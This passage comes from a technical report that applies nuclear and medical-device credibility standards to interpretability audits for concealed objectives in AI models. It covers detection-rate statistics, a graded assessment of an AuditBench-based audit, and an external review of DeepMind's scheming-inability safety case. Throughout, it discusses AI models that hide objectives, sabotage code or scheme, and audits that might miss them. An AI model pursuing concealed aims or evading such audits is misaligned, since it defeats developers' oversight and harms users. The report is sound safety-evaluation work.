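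Pál and Makai prefer to count the runs that stay below the limit rather than use the highest value. The same counting works for an audit, where each planted objective is either found or missed. Suppose an AI interpreter finds the planted objective in all of 59 independent cases. If its true detection rate were 95% or lower, the probability of a perfect score would be at most 0.95⁵⁹, or 4.8%. The result therefore supports a detection rate of at least 95%, with 95% confidence.

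Higher rates need many more cases:

| Detection rate to support, with 95% confidence | Cases needed with no miss | Cases needed with one miss |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 29 | 46 |
| 95% | 59 | 93 |
| 99% | 299 | 473 |
| 99.9% | 2,995 | 4,742 |

As a rule of thumb, the number of cases needed without a miss is 3 divided by the miss rate the developer will accept. The developer has to choose a row before the test begins. If the interpreter misses case 30 and the developer rewrites its prompt, the count starts again with new cases. The same arithmetic applies to false alarms, so 59 clean models with no flags support a false-alarm rate of at most 5%.

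The reactor rule's 95% may be too low for audits, because it applies only after a pipe has already broken. In the IAEA's classification, accidents that a plant's design must withstand occur between once in 100 and once in 10,000 reactor-years. If a large break happens once in 10,000 reactor-years and the plant then exceeds a limit 5% of the time, the limit is exceeded this way once in 200,000 reactor-years. In an audit, no rare event has to happen before the 5% applies. If one model in ten had a concealed objective, a 5% miss rate would let through one harmful model in every 200 audited. A developer who audits many models for high-stakes use has good reason to aim for the last row of the table.

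Published detection rates are far below what the first row requires. In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri and colleagues report that an investigator agent identified the hidden behaviour in 35.5% of runs with ordinary chat access, and in 58.0% with the best additional tool. The scoring was lenient, because a run counted as a success if any of the agent's ten final guesses was right. On the hardest type of model, the average over all tools was 22.2%. The agent ran on Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model from 2025, and newer interpreters may do much better. Still, an agent with a 58.0% success rate would have almost no chance of finding 59 objectives in a row.

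### Why variants of one objective are not separate cases

A developer could produce 59 planted models in an afternoon by planting the same objective with 59 random seeds. An interpreter would probably either find this objective every time or miss it every time, so the 59 results contain little more information than one. With 95% confidence, one success in one case supports only a detection rate of at least 5%.

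In *AuditBench*, the agent's success rate depended heavily on the behaviour it had to identify. The researchers trained each of 14 behaviours into models in four ways, and the agent investigated every model 16 times with each set of tools. With chat access alone, it identified an excessive concern for animal welfare in 60 of 64 runs, but a habit of deferring to mistaken users in only 17 of 64. A gap that large would be practically impossible if every run had the same chance of success.

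Survey statisticians have a rough correction for grouped data. For n cases in groups of m, the effective number of independent cases is

n_eff = n / [1 + (m − 1)ρ],

where ρ is the intraclass correlation, here a measure from 0 to 1 of how alike the results within a group are. Suppose a developer has 60 planted models, made up of three objectives with 20 variants each, and ρ is 0.5. The effective number is then about six, and six successes out of six support a detection rate of only 61%. A perfect score also makes ρ impossible to estimate, since there is no variation left to compare. The cautious course is to count each objective once.

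By that count, even a perfect score on all 56 models would be 14 successes out of 14, which supports a detection rate of at least 81%. Sheshadri and colleagues used six of the 14 behaviours to develop their tools. Without those six, a perfect score would support a rate of at least 69%.

Variants are still useful for finding out what makes an objective hard to detect, such as the training method or the size of the model, but they are a poor way to increase the number of independent cases. A developer who needs 59 such cases should plant objectives that differ in content, trigger and training method, preferably with several teams choosing them separately.

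The confidence level also depends on what the cases are a sample of. A reactor analyst can write down a distribution for each input, even if it rests on judgement, but nobody has one for the concealed objectives that training might produce. Researchers therefore can't draw 59 such objectives at random. The confidence level applies to the process that generated the planted cases, and to real objectives only if that process resembles ordinary training.

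### What a clean report leaves

The following example is illustrative, and all its inputs are invented. Before the audit, the probability that the coding assistant has a concealed objective is 10%. The audit raises a false alarm on 5% of innocent models and detects a fraction d of concealed objectives. It reports nothing. By Bayes' rule, the probability that the assistant has a concealed objective anyway is

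P = 0.1(1 − d) / [0.1(1 − d) + 0.9 × 0.95].

If d is 90%, P is 0.01 / 0.865, or about 1.2%. If d is 30%, P is 0.07 / 0.925, or about 7.6%. A clean report from the better audit reduces the probability by almost nine-tenths, and one from the worse audit by about a quarter.

Suppose the developer got the 90% figure by finding 54 of 60 independent planted objectives. From sampling error alone, the true rate on such objectives could be as low as 81%, the lower bound at 95% confidence. Detection on natural objectives could be far lower, for the reasons in the previous section. The 30% figure represents that possibility.

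| Basis for the detection rate | d | Probability of a concealed objective after a clean report |
|---|---|---|
| Observed rate on planted objectives | 90% | 1.2% |
| Lower bound, allowing for sampling error | 81% | 2.2% |
| Natural objectives are harder to detect | 30% | 7.6% |

With ten times as many planted cases and the same success rate, the lower bound would rise to about 88%, and the probability in the second row would fall from 2.2% to 1.4%. The third row would not change. So in this example the applicability gap is much larger than the sampling error.

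The assumption that natural objectives resemble planted ones is a model-form assumption, and engineers' remedies for such assumptions transfer unevenly. A bias correction would need a set of natural objectives with known answers, which developers don't have. Adding extra margin requires a rough idea of the error's size and direction, and developers know neither.

Restricting the use requires neither. The developer can keep to the narrower claim described earlier and have people review the assistant's code, so that the release doesn't depend on the missing figure. But the audit then justifies much less than the developer probably wanted.

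### A margin for a yes-or-no claim

A plant at 1,900 degrees is further from the temperature limit than one at 2,150. A model either has a concealed objective or doesn't, so the claim that it has none has no comparable margin. Without a margin, a developer can't tell whether an error in the evidence is small or large enough to reverse the conclusion. A developer who wants a margin has to replace the claim with one about a measurable quantity.

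The obvious way to measure the margin is by the probability of a concealed objective after the audit. If the developer would tolerate 5%, a result of 1.2% leaves a margin of 3.8 percentage points, and a result of 7.6% fails. Lin and Dinh do something similar for simulations. They express adequacy as degrees of belief in different levels of accuracy, and combine these with the cost of each possible consequence to get an expected loss. Their costs are synthetic, and they say the approach is at an early stage. For an audit, the starting probability causes more trouble, because two reviewers could disagree about it indefinitely. If it is 30% instead of 10%, a clean report with 90% detection leaves a probability of 4.3%, and the margin shrinks to 0.7 points without any change in the evidence.

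It is easier to measure how often the assistant does harm. If it completes 2,995 test tasks without sabotaging any, its sabotage rate on such tasks is at most 0.1%, with 95% confidence. That leaves a comfortable margin below a limit of 1%, but at a million tasks a day, it would still mean up to 1,000 acts of sabotage daily. The bound also fails if the assistant can tell the tests from real work.

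A third option is to use the blended models described earlier, in which researchers can strengthen a planted behaviour by degrees. They could find the weakest blend in which the audit still reliably detects the objective, and the weakest blend that does unacceptable harm. If the audit works down to a strength of 0.2 and harm begins at 0.6, the margin is a factor of three. This is closer to the engineer's idea of a margin, because it measures how far below the harmful level an objective's strength can fall before the audit stops detecting it reliably.

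No one seems to have reported such a margin. A margin measured for one training method may not hold for another, since Szablewski and colleagues found that models with equally strong quirks differed widely in how readable they were. An objective that acts on a single rare trigger could also appear weak on average but do great damage when triggered.

The most workable margin may therefore be based on the deployment rather than the model's motives. The developer sets a limit on tolerable damage, has testers attempt sabotage under the planned controls, and calculates an upper bound on the damage that could occur despite those controls. The gap between the limit and the bound is a margin in the ordinary sense, and adding controls increases it. As with AI control, the result depends on the testers' skill. The audit would then be additional evidence, and the release decision would no longer rest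 on its uncertain detection rate.

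## Credibility levels and a worked assessment of an interpretability claim

Even an audit that serves only as additional evidence must be somewhat credible, and whoever decides on a release needs to know its weaknesses. V&V 40 divides credibility into 13 factors. Its users set a target for each factor and grade each separately.

### Thirteen factors and their grades

*Recommendations for finite element modelling of nickel-titanium stents* sets out the factors in three groups:

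- Verification has five: software quality assurance, numerical code verification, discretisation error (the error from dividing the problem into cells), numerical solver error and use error.
- Validation has six: the model's form, the model's inputs, the test samples, the test conditions, whether model and test had equivalent inputs, and the comparison of outputs.
- Applicability has two: the relevance of the quantities compared, and the relevance of the validation to the context of use.

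Each factor has at least one gradation, a written scale of activities from weakest to strongest. In Pathmanathan's example, the three grades for the number of test samples run from (a), a single sample, to (c), enough for statistical conclusions. Gradations have two, three or four grades, so (c) is the top grade for some factors but not for others. Users can also write their own gradations. *Design and execution of a verification, validation, and uncertainty quantification plan*, a heart-pump study, uses the standard's wording for most factors. It reports the highest possible, target and achieved grades for each factor. The model risk was 3 out of 5, so the team aimed for at least a medium grade on most factors.

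*Risk-informed credibility goals for finite element simulation of rib bone plates* (Park and Lee, 2026) applied the standard to titanium plates that surgeons fix to broken ribs. Park and Lee considered two contexts of use for one simulation of a standard test that bends a plate between four rollers. In the first, a manufacturer adds screw holes and relies on the simulation alone to show that the plate still performs as well. In the second, the manufacturer physically tests new curved plates, and the simulation only supports the measurements. Park and Lee graded the consequence as medium in both cases, because a failed plate could mean another operation. They graded the simulation's influence as high in the first case and medium in the second.

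They could have written separate goals for the two uses. Instead, they applied the stricter set to both and varied only the error they would accept, 5% of the measured value in the first use and 10% in the second. These are four of their 23 graded items:

| Item | Grade | Top grade | What the team did |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rigour of the output comparison | d | d | Included the uncertainty of both simulation and test |
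| Use error | c | d | Had colleagues check the key inputs and outputs |
| Number of test samples | b | c | Tested five plates, of which four gave usable results |
| Number of test conditions | a | c | Used one bending set-up |

The lowest grade in the last row may be good enough here, since the question is how the plate performs in that same test. It would be too low for a claim about how plates survive years of breathing, and the (d) in the first row would not make up for it. A total score would hide this weakness, so V&V 40 matches each factor to the model risk individually and does not add up the grades.

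### Sandia's and NASA's scales

Maturity scales use the same numbered levels for every aspect they assess. Sandia's 2007 predictive capability maturity model, for example, gives each of six elements a level from 0 to 3. *Why Model Credibility Isn't Enough* (Barbedienne, Lanugue and colleagues, 2026) lists the elements as the fidelity of the geometry, the fidelity of the physics and materials, code verification, solution verification (V&V 40's calculation verification), validation, and uncertainty quantification with sensitivity analysis. Level 0 means little or no assessment, and level 3 means a thorough assessment with independent review, for decisions that depend mainly on the simulation.

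NASA (2024) grades 11 factors from 0 to 4 in NASA-STD-7009B, the current edition of its standard for models and simulations. Five concern how the developers built the model: the origin of the data, verification, validation, technical review and management of the process. The other six concern a particular use of it. They are the match with the model's permissible uses, the origin of the inputs, the uncertainty, the sensitivity of the results, and again review and management. The levels for validation are, in outline:

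| Level | Validation evidence |
|---|---|
| 4 | Agreement with the real system in its operating environment, across its full range and for every output |
| 3 | Agreement with the real system in a representative environment, across much of its range and for all important outputs |
| 2 | Agreement with a representative system, for at least some important outputs |
| 1 | A clearly stated problem and a sound conceptual model |
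| 0 | Insufficient evidence |

At level 2 and above, a more detailed simulation that meets the same level can replace the measurements. A team must meet every condition of a level to claim it, and must meet level 1 before claiming any higher level.

On this scale, a claim that a model has no concealed objectives can't get above level 2 if the audit behind it was tested only on models with planted objectives. Level 3 requires data from the real system, here the target model, and nobody has a list of its concealed objectives to compare with the audit's results. A positive finding could go higher, because researchers can test it on the target itself. Even level 2 assumes that the planted models are representative, which the readability experiments give good reason to doubt. Level 1 requires a sound conceptual model, and there is no agreed account of what a concealed objective looks like inside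 a network, so a strict grader might assign level 0.

NASA doesn't prescribe what level a project must reach. Teams must determine and report their levels, and decision-makers then judge how much influence the results should have. V&V 40 instead starts with the intended influence and uses it to set the required credibility. That order better prevents a team from choosing goals that its results already meet. NASA's order suits a developer who already has an audit report and needs to know how far to rely on it.

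Drug regulators have taken up V&V 40's approach too. In November 2024, the International Council for Harmonisation (ICH), which brings together regulators and drug companies, released a draft of its M15 guideline. It covers models that predict, for example, how a drug moves through the body and what effect a dose will have. Like V&V 40, the draft starts from a question of interest and a context of use, and considers both the model's influence and the consequence of a wrong decision.

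### What a score can hide

Barbedienne and colleagues write that Sandia's model gives a quick view of a simulation's strengths and weaknesses. They also describe an industry framework that plots the scores on a spider chart with one axis for each aspect, so a weak aspect appears as a dent in the shape. Another framework, from the French institute IRT SystemX, sets a minimum score for every axis and takes into account how critical the simulation is. The minimums prevent a team from using a high score on one axis to make up for a low score on another.

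Averaging the scores removes this protection. Suppose an audit scores 4 on four of NASA's development factors and 0 on validation, because nobody has tested its method on a case with a known answer. The average is 3.2 out of 4, a high score for a method that may not work at all. NASA tells users to avoid combining the factors because it considers them largely independent.

The individual scores may be unreliable too. Lin and Dinh argue that the descriptive wording of Sandia's model can lead to inconsistent criteria, and that the model doesn't explicitly cover scaling or whether the test data apply to the real system. Barbedienne and colleagues add that most frameworks depend on what developers report about their own work, and that there are few ways to check those reports.

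A study can also get high grades despite a flaw that no factor covers. Park and Lee tried six values for the friction between plate and rollers and kept 0.1 because it agreed best with their bench tests. They then validated the simulation against the same tests, and all five outputs came within the 5% limit. With friction of 0.05, or of 0.2 and above, at least one output would have fallen outside it. The agreement is weaker evidence than it appears because they had used the same tests to choose the friction value, and none of the 23 graded items reflects this.

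Barbedienne and colleagues also point out that a system made of several models may not be credible even if each model is, because their tolerable errors can add up to an intolerable one. An AI audit in which a language model reads the output of an autoencoder is such a system. In Sheshadri and colleagues' tests on 56 planted models, some tools that gave good evidence alone did not help the agent that used them. Grading the tool and the interpreter separately would not reveal this problem, so the combination needs its own grade.

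### Five tiers of trust

Two proposals from November 2026 set out ways to evaluate interpretability methods. Sanchez and Yu call theirs TRUST, and its five tiers ask for progressively stronger independent evidence:

1. The AI system predicts well, the interpretation reflects how the system decides, and the result is useful to particular people for a particular task.
2. Independent experts can review the output rigorously in a realistic amount of time.
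3. The output stays stable under small changes, and different readers understand it in the same way.
4. The method works on dozens of varied tasks, including some with known answers.
5. The output leads to a new experiment or intervention, and the result confirms it.

Sanchez and Yu grade four methods as robust, partial or unaddressed on each tier. The best performer is iterative random forest, an algorithm that finds interacting factors in biological data, which is robust on three tiers and partial on the second and fourth. Generative causal testing turns models of brain activity into hypotheses about which topics activate a region of the brain, then has a language model write stories on those topics for volunteers in a scanner. It is robust on the fifth tier but only partial on the first four, so a method can reach Tier 5 without having cleared the tiers below.

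The grades are also partly self-assessments, because Yu helped develop all four methods. In the fruit-fly study, iterative random forest gets credit on the fifth tier because published experiments supported 80% of its 20 leading pairs, but agreement with existing literature is weaker than the prospective test the tier describes. The evidence from the study of thickened heart muscle is stronger, because later laboratory work confirmed four of the five genes and gene pairs the method had suggested.

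An audit that finds a concealed objective could reach the fifth tier. For example, the interpreter might predict that the coding assistant will sabotage files that mention a certain company, and an experiment could confirm the prediction. An audit that finds no concealed objective gives researchers no such prediction to test, so its conclusion has almost no way of reaching the top of this scale.

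### Five dimensions and five guardrails

Barez and colleagues evaluate a finding on five dimensions, each with several metrics:

| Dimension | What it measures |
|---|---|
| Attribution faithfulness | Whether the importance a method assigns to components matches the effect of changing them |
| Completeness | How much of the behaviour the identified components account for |
| Stability | Whether the finding survives new seeds, settings and paraphrases |
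| Causal validity | Whether the components are necessary, sufficient and specific to the behaviour |
| Human interpretability | Whether people can understand and use the explanation |

Specificity adds something to the intervention scores described earlier. It is the effect of an intervention on the target behaviour, divided by the sum of its effects on that behaviour and a set of control behaviours:

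specificity = |effect on target| / Σ |effect on each behaviour|.

In a hypothetical example, disabling a component cuts sabotage by 30 percentage points and changes each of four harmless coding habits by 5 points. The component's specificity is 30 / (30 + 4 × 5) = 0.6. A component that affected only sabotage would score 1.

One measure of human interpretability compares how well people predict the model's behaviour with and without the explanation. If they predict 70% of new cases correctly with it and 62% without, the explanation scores 8 percentage points, however convincing it sounds. Barez and colleagues ask researchers to report results on all five dimensions, not just the favourable ones, and concede that any threshold for success may be arbitrary.

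They add five layers of guardrails for automated pipelines. First, human experts check a random sample of the explanations, for example 5%, without knowing which ones the automated checks have flagged. Second, the pipeline repeats its work with different settings and tests some explanations by intervention. Third, it is tested on features built to fool it. Fourth, it reports calibrated confidence and estimated error rates, which auditors measure partly on features with known explanations. Fifth, regulators should treat unchecked automated output as weak evidence and re-evaluate old findings whenever the pipeline or the target model changes.

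The first layer is better at estimating average error rates than at finding rare faults. If a pipeline writes 100,000 explanations, experts who read 5,000 of them can estimate the overall error rate quite precisely. But if a single wrong explanation conceals the trigger for sabotage, the sample has a 95% chance of missing it.

Neither proposal specifies how the required evidence should increase with the risk of a decision. TRUST's first tier ties the interpretation to a task and its users, but the framework does not determine which tier a release decision needs. Barez and colleagues come closest in their fifth layer, where regulators must ensure versioning and reproducibility for safety-relevant uses. A developer could follow either proposal and still not know whether the audit was good enough for release. V&V 40 would add a way to set the required grades from the model risk.

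### From credibility factors to interpretability checks

The mapping below is this report's own and does not come from a published source. It pairs each of V&V 40's 13 factors with a check on an audit.

| V&V 40 factor | Check on an interpretability audit |
|---|---|
| Software quality assurance | Record the versions of the interpreter, prompts and tools, and rerun a fixed test set after each change |
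| Numerical code verification | Run the tool on networks with known contents and on networks with random weights |
| Discretisation error | Vary the size of the dictionary and the layer |
| Numerical solver error | Retrain the tool with new seeds and for longer |
| Use error | Fix the number of runs, report them all, and give the interpreter scrambled tool output |
| Model form | Compare with an auditor that has no access to internals, and with a different kind of tool |
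| Model inputs | Vary the prompts and passages that produce the activations |
| Test samples | Use many independent planted objectives, along with clean models |
| Test conditions | Vary the planting method, the trigger and how test-like the prompts look |
| Equivalent inputs | Give the interpreter the same access and budget in the trial as in the real audit |
| Output comparison | Measure detection and false alarms against answers hidden from the auditors |
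| Relevance of quantities | Check that the objectives in the trial would cause the kind of harm at issue |
| Relevance of validation to the use | Test whether success on planted objectives predicts success elsewhere |

The checks in the third and fourth rows transfer least well because they can show that a result is fragile but not how far it is from the truth.

An audit also needs two checks that V&V 40 does not list. The first is whether the developer tuned the tools on the same planted models later used as the test, as Park and Lee did with friction. The second, for the reasons given earlier, is whether anyone has trained the target to satisfy the detector.

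### "No concealed objective was detected"

Suppose an AI interpreter reports that it detected no concealed objective in the coding assistant. Its developer used the agent and tools from *AuditBench*, Sheshadri and colleagues' set of 56 planted models, so their results serve as the audit's test record. Six factors are enough to decide the outcome. Their gradations, also a construction, are:

| Factor | (a) | (b) | (c) |
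|---|---|---|---|
| Use error | One run, or only the best | Several runs, all reported | As (b), plus a test with scrambled tool output |
| Model form | No baseline | Comparison with an auditor that can only converse with the model | As (b), plus a count of objectives that audit and behavioural tests both miss |
| Test samples | One planted objective | Several independent objectives | Enough objectives and clean models to bound both error rates |
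| Test conditions | One planting method | Several planting methods | As (b), with both test-like and ordinary prompts |
| Output comparison | Detection rate only | Detection and false-alarm rates | Both, with confidence bounds and limits fixed beforehand |
| Relevance of validation to the use | Resemblance to natural objectives assumed | Correct predictions for new planting methods or model sizes | Blind detection of natural objectives that people found by other means |

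The test record gets a (b) on the first four because it includes repeated runs, a chat-only baseline and 14 behaviours planted in four ways. It gets only an (a) on the last two because it includes no clean models or natural objectives.

The next table compares these grades with the levels that each of the three contexts of use seems to require. The levels for the second context are based on an assumption of medium influence, which makes the model risk 4.

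| Factor | Triage | One line among several | Main ground for deployment | Evidence reaches |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Use error | b | b | c | b |
| Model form | a | c | c | b |
| Test samples | a | b | c | b |
| Test conditions | a | b | c | b |
| Output comparison | b | b | c | a |
| Relevance of validation to the use | a | b | c | a |

For triage, the audit falls short only on output comparison. The missing false-alarm rate matters even here, because an audit that flags every version gives no useful order. Suppose one of 20 versions has a concealed objective, the audit flags it with probability d, and it flags each clean version with probability a. If people examine the flagged versions first, and otherwise in random order, the average position of the bad version in the queue is

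10.5 − 9.5(d − a).

With invented values of d = 0.6 and a = 0.2, its average position is 6.7, compared with 10.5 in a random order. If a is also 0.6, the audit does no better than a random order.

Pathmanathan advises device makers who miss a credibility goal to consider explaining why the results are still adequate. The developer can give such an explanation for triage, because people will examine every version anyway and a poor order wastes only their time. The developer can therefore use the audit for triage while running it on some clean models to measure the rate that is still missing.

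As one line of evidence among several, the audit falls short on three factors. Model form needs a (c) here because the audit's value depends on whether it catches objectives that the behavioural tests miss, and nobody has counted how often both miss the same one. The false-alarm rate is still missing, and good scores on familiar planting methods haven't yet predicted the score on a new one. The developer can report the audit's result as background, but should give it no weight in the case for release until someone closes these gaps. Most of the work looks feasible. The developer could add clean models, run the behavioural tests on the same planted models, and record a prediction before trying a new planting method.

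If the audit is the main ground for deployment, it falls short on all six factors and is judged inadequate. A larger and better trial could raise the first five grades to (c). Raising the sixth requires natural objectives with known answers, which a developer can't simply produce. Barez and colleagues' comparison of research approaches also supports this verdict, because it rates automated interpretability low on robustness to deception. They recommend pursuing complete mechanistic understanding to anyone whose long-term goal is to guarantee that harmful behaviour is absent, but they rate that approach low on scalability, so it offers no quick replacement for the audit.

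The required levels are judgements, and another reviewer might set them differently. If every requirement were lowered by one grade, where a lower grade exists, the audit would pass for triage and as one line of evidence among several, so the second verdict depends on how strict the reviewer is. Even with requirements this much looser, the audit would still fail as the main ground, on both output comparison and relevance to the use.

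### Whether a grade gives weak evidence false authority

Some researchers may prefer not to use grades. A row of letters looks like a measurement, although people chose the scales and the requirements. When a company announces that its audit "meets level (b)", few readers will ask what (b) means. Barez and colleagues warn that automated pipelines can produce explanations that seem rigorous but are incomplete, and that researchers may then trust them too much. An official-sounding label could make this worse, especially if it comes from a standard whose reputation is based on its use with heart pumps.

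A single label, such as a tier number or an average, does carry this danger. A table of separate grades is harder to misuse because it includes the grades that are unfavourable to the developer. If the developer reports only that "no concealed objective was detected", an outsider has nothing specific to dispute. A table lets the outsider point to the (a) for output comparison, ask why the developer released the model without a false-alarm rate, and expect an answer about that rate. The outsider can also dispute the gradation itself, for instance by arguing that 14 behaviours are too few for a (b).

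This defence depends on reporting the shortfall alongside the claim. Anyone summarising the assessment for executives or the press will probably keep the reassuring sentence and drop the table. NASA addresses a similar problem by requiring engineers to put a warning on the results when they use a model outside its permitted uses or beyond the conditions in which they tested it. They must specify which limit they exceeded, by how much, and how this affects the results.

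For the coding assistant, such a warning could read: "The method was tested on 14 planted behaviours, and its false-alarm rate is unknown. It has never been tested on an objective that arose by itself, so this result alone does not support release." The warning is short enough to print beneath the finding wherever it appears.

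## Who reviews the evidence and what approval requires

A caveat on a finding does little good if the developer who writes it also decides whether to act on it. In nuclear power, different organisations do these jobs. A company that wants to base a safety claim on a new method of accident calculation has to convince the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), whose staff can reject the method or restrict its use.

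### A nuclear method under review

When a fuel company develops a new evaluation model for pipe breaks, the NRC's Regulatory Guide 1.203 covers how the company should build and test it. Its companion, section 15.0.2 of the Standard Review Plan, covers how NRC staff should review it. According to the NRC's notice announcing both documents, a review should begin whenever an owner or applicant proposes to use a model that the agency hasn't approved.

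In 1995, an anonymous letter alleged that the owner of the Maine Yankee nuclear plant had justified power increases with inadequate emergency-cooling calculations. The NRC then limited the plant to about 90% of full power. *Draft Regulatory Guide DG-1120 and Standard Review Plan Section 15.0.2* (2002), by the Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards (ACRS), traces the new guidance to the lessons of Maine Yankee and to the committee's own concerns about the AP600, a reactor design with passive cooling.

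Besides its results, the company must give the NRC a description of the accident, a theory manual, a user manual, an account of every comparison with experiments, a sample uncertainty calculation and a quality assurance plan. A qualified engineer must be able to follow the documents without asking the people who wrote them. Reviewers also check that either the code stops with an error message when a user leaves out an input or enters one outside the acceptable range, or the company has an independent person look for such mistakes.

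A lead reviewer works out what expertise the review needs and assembles specialists, some of whom may have to come from outside the reactor office. These reviewers then decide whether the package is complete enough to review. If it isn't, they send the company a letter listing what is missing and don't start the detailed review. Otherwise, they go through it in detail and put their questions in writing, as requests for additional information. The agency prefers to sort questions and answers by issue, so that a later reader can follow a single dispute from start to finish.

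Approximations in the equations need particular care. The equations for mass, momentum and energy are exact apart from the assumptions used to derive them, but they contain more unknowns than equations. Modellers fill the gap with closure relationships, which are often approximations fitted to experiments. A common one gives the heat flowing from a hot surface into a fluid:

q = h (T_surface − T_fluid).

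Here q is the heat flow per unit area and h is a coefficient. The formula omits the heat that the surface radiates, so it fails where radiation matters, even if the conservation equations are sound. Reviewers must confirm that each closure relationship holds across the full range of conditions in the accident. An AI audit has no underlying conservation equations, so its reviewers would have to ask over what range each step is valid.

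Reviewers also look for good results that come from errors cancelling out. In one of the NRC's examples, a code predicted peak cladding temperatures well as water rose through the core, but it got the proportion of steam wrong, even though steam is an important influence on those temperatures. The company must therefore compare its code's predictions with all the important measurements from a test.

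The staff can also run their own calculations, which may show that the company ranked a phenomenon too low or understated an uncertainty. A simple formula is sometimes enough, and for harder cases the staff can consult the agency's research office.

The advisory committee gives an independent opinion but doesn't make the decision. By the time it reviewed the draft guidance in 2002, companies had complained about having to repeat the whole process for every small change to an approved method, and the staff had responded with a graded approach. The committee supported the idea and told the staff to reconcile differences between the two drafts. Under the version the NRC adopted, the depth of review depends on how new the change is, how complex the accident is, how conservative the method is and how much the plant itself has changed. The committee may never see a routine method, however. According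 to an NRC transcript from July 2026, it now gives priority to new reactors and new or revised safety standards.

The reviewers conclude with a report in which they accept or reject the method for its intended use. To accept it, they need a clear demonstration that it is "getting the right answer for the right reasons", with no sign that the company tuned the code to match one measurement. They record what they examined, what they found, and what they did not examine and why.

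They can also attach limits. The company must write those limits into its own description of the method, because the NRC can legally enforce only what is in the approved description. The warning proposed for the coding assistant's audit would not be legally enforceable, and anyone could repeat the finding without it.

### Errors found after approval

An owner's duties continue after approval. Under 10 CFR 50.46, a total change of more than 50 degrees Fahrenheit in the calculated peak cladding temperature triggers the 30-day report described earlier. The report must propose a schedule for a new analysis or other action. Smaller changes go into an annual report.

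Suppose a plant has a calculated peak of 2,100 degrees and the limit is 2,200. If an error understated the peak by 60 degrees, the corrected figure is 2,160, which is within the limit, but the owner must still report the error. If the error was 110 degrees, the corrected figure is above the limit, and the owner must also take immediate steps to show that the plant complies or to make it comply. The lower threshold for reporting lets the regulator learn that a method is unreliable before the plant fails the test.

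The duty appears not to have changed through August 2026. NRC's *Effective Dates for Sections of Title 10* (2026), last updated on 27 August, lists no change to the relevant part of the regulations since mid-July, the date of the rule text cited earlier.

Barrett and colleagues propose a rule for a fictional robotics company that uses an AI coding agent. The company's safety claim lasts three months, and if the underlying model changes version, the agent can't merge code into the company's products until the company has validated it again. This is stricter than the nuclear rule, which often lets a plant keep running during the new analysis. The stricter rule is reasonable because an engineer can usually estimate how many degrees a correction changes a cladding temperature, while nobody has a similar estimate for the effect of a new version of a language model.

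Medical-device makers can get advice much earlier than applicants to the NRC, whose detailed review starts with a finished method. If device makers bring the FDA their credibility plan before carrying it out, as the agency recommends, reviewers can object to a poor comparator or a low credibility goal while the plan is still easy to change. This advice doesn't commit the FDA to accepting the results, and it can still refuse the device. An AI developer could easily arrange a similar early consultation, but its adviser wouldn't have the power to refuse approval, which gives device makers a reason to listen to the FDA.

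### What the review depends on

A fuel company answers questions from the regulator's staff because it can't use its method until they are satisfied. The staff can demand proprietary reports that the public never sees, and they have the expertise to recognise a bad answer. They can also compare the method with experiments that the applicant didn't control, including tests by governments and foreign institutes. Each of these is less useful without the others. An expert with full access can only advise if they have no power to refuse approval, and a regulator who has that power still has to trust the applicant if it can't see the evidence.

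Frontier AI developers in the United States need no comparable approval to release a model. Many have safety frameworks, which are company policies meant to keep catastrophic risks at an acceptable level. In *A Grading Rubric for AI Safety Frameworks*, Alaga, Schuett and Anderljung (2024) observed that without a universal standard, each developer decides for itself what is acceptable. They proposed grading frameworks from A to F on seven criteria, including third-party scrutiny. One way to grade a framework is through an audit in which outsiders see confidential information and talk to key staff. A failing grade would stop a release only if someone had the authority to act on it.

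Other arrangements can be judged by what evidence reviewers see and whether they can refuse a release. A system card, which a developer publishes about its own model, contains only what the developer chose to disclose. A government institute that tests models by agreement may get better access, but the developer doesn't need its approval to release a model. An evaluator who works inside a company may see even more, but can block a release only if the company or the law grants a veto. Companies can withdraw from a voluntary accord but not from a state law that requires an audit, though such a law may not give anyone the power to refuse a release.

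### An outside review of DeepMind's safety case

In 2025, Google DeepMind argued in a published safety case that its model Gemini 2.5 Pro couldn't cause severe harm by scheming, which means covertly pursuing aims its developer didn't intend. Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues examined the argument as outside reviewers in *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026).

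Let S stand for stealth equal to that of the most skilled humans, and A for basic situational awareness, meaning some understanding of what the model is and what situation it is in. DeepMind's first premise was

severe harm by scheming requires S and A.

DeepMind then used tests to argue that the model lacked S or A. If the premise is true, lacking either one is enough.

Six reviewers each spent about a day a week on the case for three months. They read the published paper, DeepMind's safety framework and the model card. DeepMind clarified the main claim before the reviewers began and could comment on a draft near the end. The reviewers highlight this limited contact as a difference from the earlier review of Anthropic's sabotage risk reports by METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models.

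The reviewers first had to work out what the case covered. They couldn't tell whether DeepMind had used it to decide on deployment or had published it only as research. The paper didn't define severe harm, so they defined it as losses above $1 billion, 100 to 1,000 deaths, or thousands of casualties from one incident. They also couldn't tell whether "the model" included tools and long-term memory, or whether "internal deployment" meant a few teams or all of Google's roughly 185,000 employees. NRC staff would probably have returned such a submission at the first check. The reviewers write that, with closer contact, they too could have rejected the case early and asked for the missing material.

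They also cited two accidents to challenge the first premise. In July 2024, a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed 8.5 million Windows computers. In August 2012, faulty software at the trading firm Knight Capital sent more than four million orders to the market in 45 minutes and cost the firm over $460 million. Both accidents required only privileged access and a failure of ordinary checks, not stealth.

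These examples weaken the premise less than they might seem to. Knight Capital's loss is below the reviewers' $1 billion threshold, and both events were mistakes, whereas DeepMind's argument concerned a model with something to hide. Still, if a mistake can pass the usual checks, a deliberate change that looks like a mistake might pass them too. DeepMind therefore needed good evidence that ordinary oversight would stop all but the stealthiest model, but the reviewers found only a short analogy with human employees.

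The reviewers judged that the test results moderately supported the claim that the model did poorly on DeepMind's tasks, but only weakly supported the claim that it lacked the abilities in real use. For example, one test checks whether a model edits a configuration file. A model may fail to make the edit because it doesn't understand its situation, or because it understands and chooses not to act. The reviewers note that DeepMind didn't use interpretability methods. Interpretability findings might help tell these explanations apart, if the findings were credible enough.

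They add that systems able to cause severe harm typically have to show failure probabilities of around one in a billion, which no known method can establish by testing behaviour alone. Showing this would take about three billion independent tests without a failure, by the rule of thumb given earlier. This is a fair objection to a case that relies almost entirely on behavioural tests, but not every line of evidence should have to meet that standard. Even the NRC asks for only 95% probability in its cladding calculation, and it relies on other protections as well.

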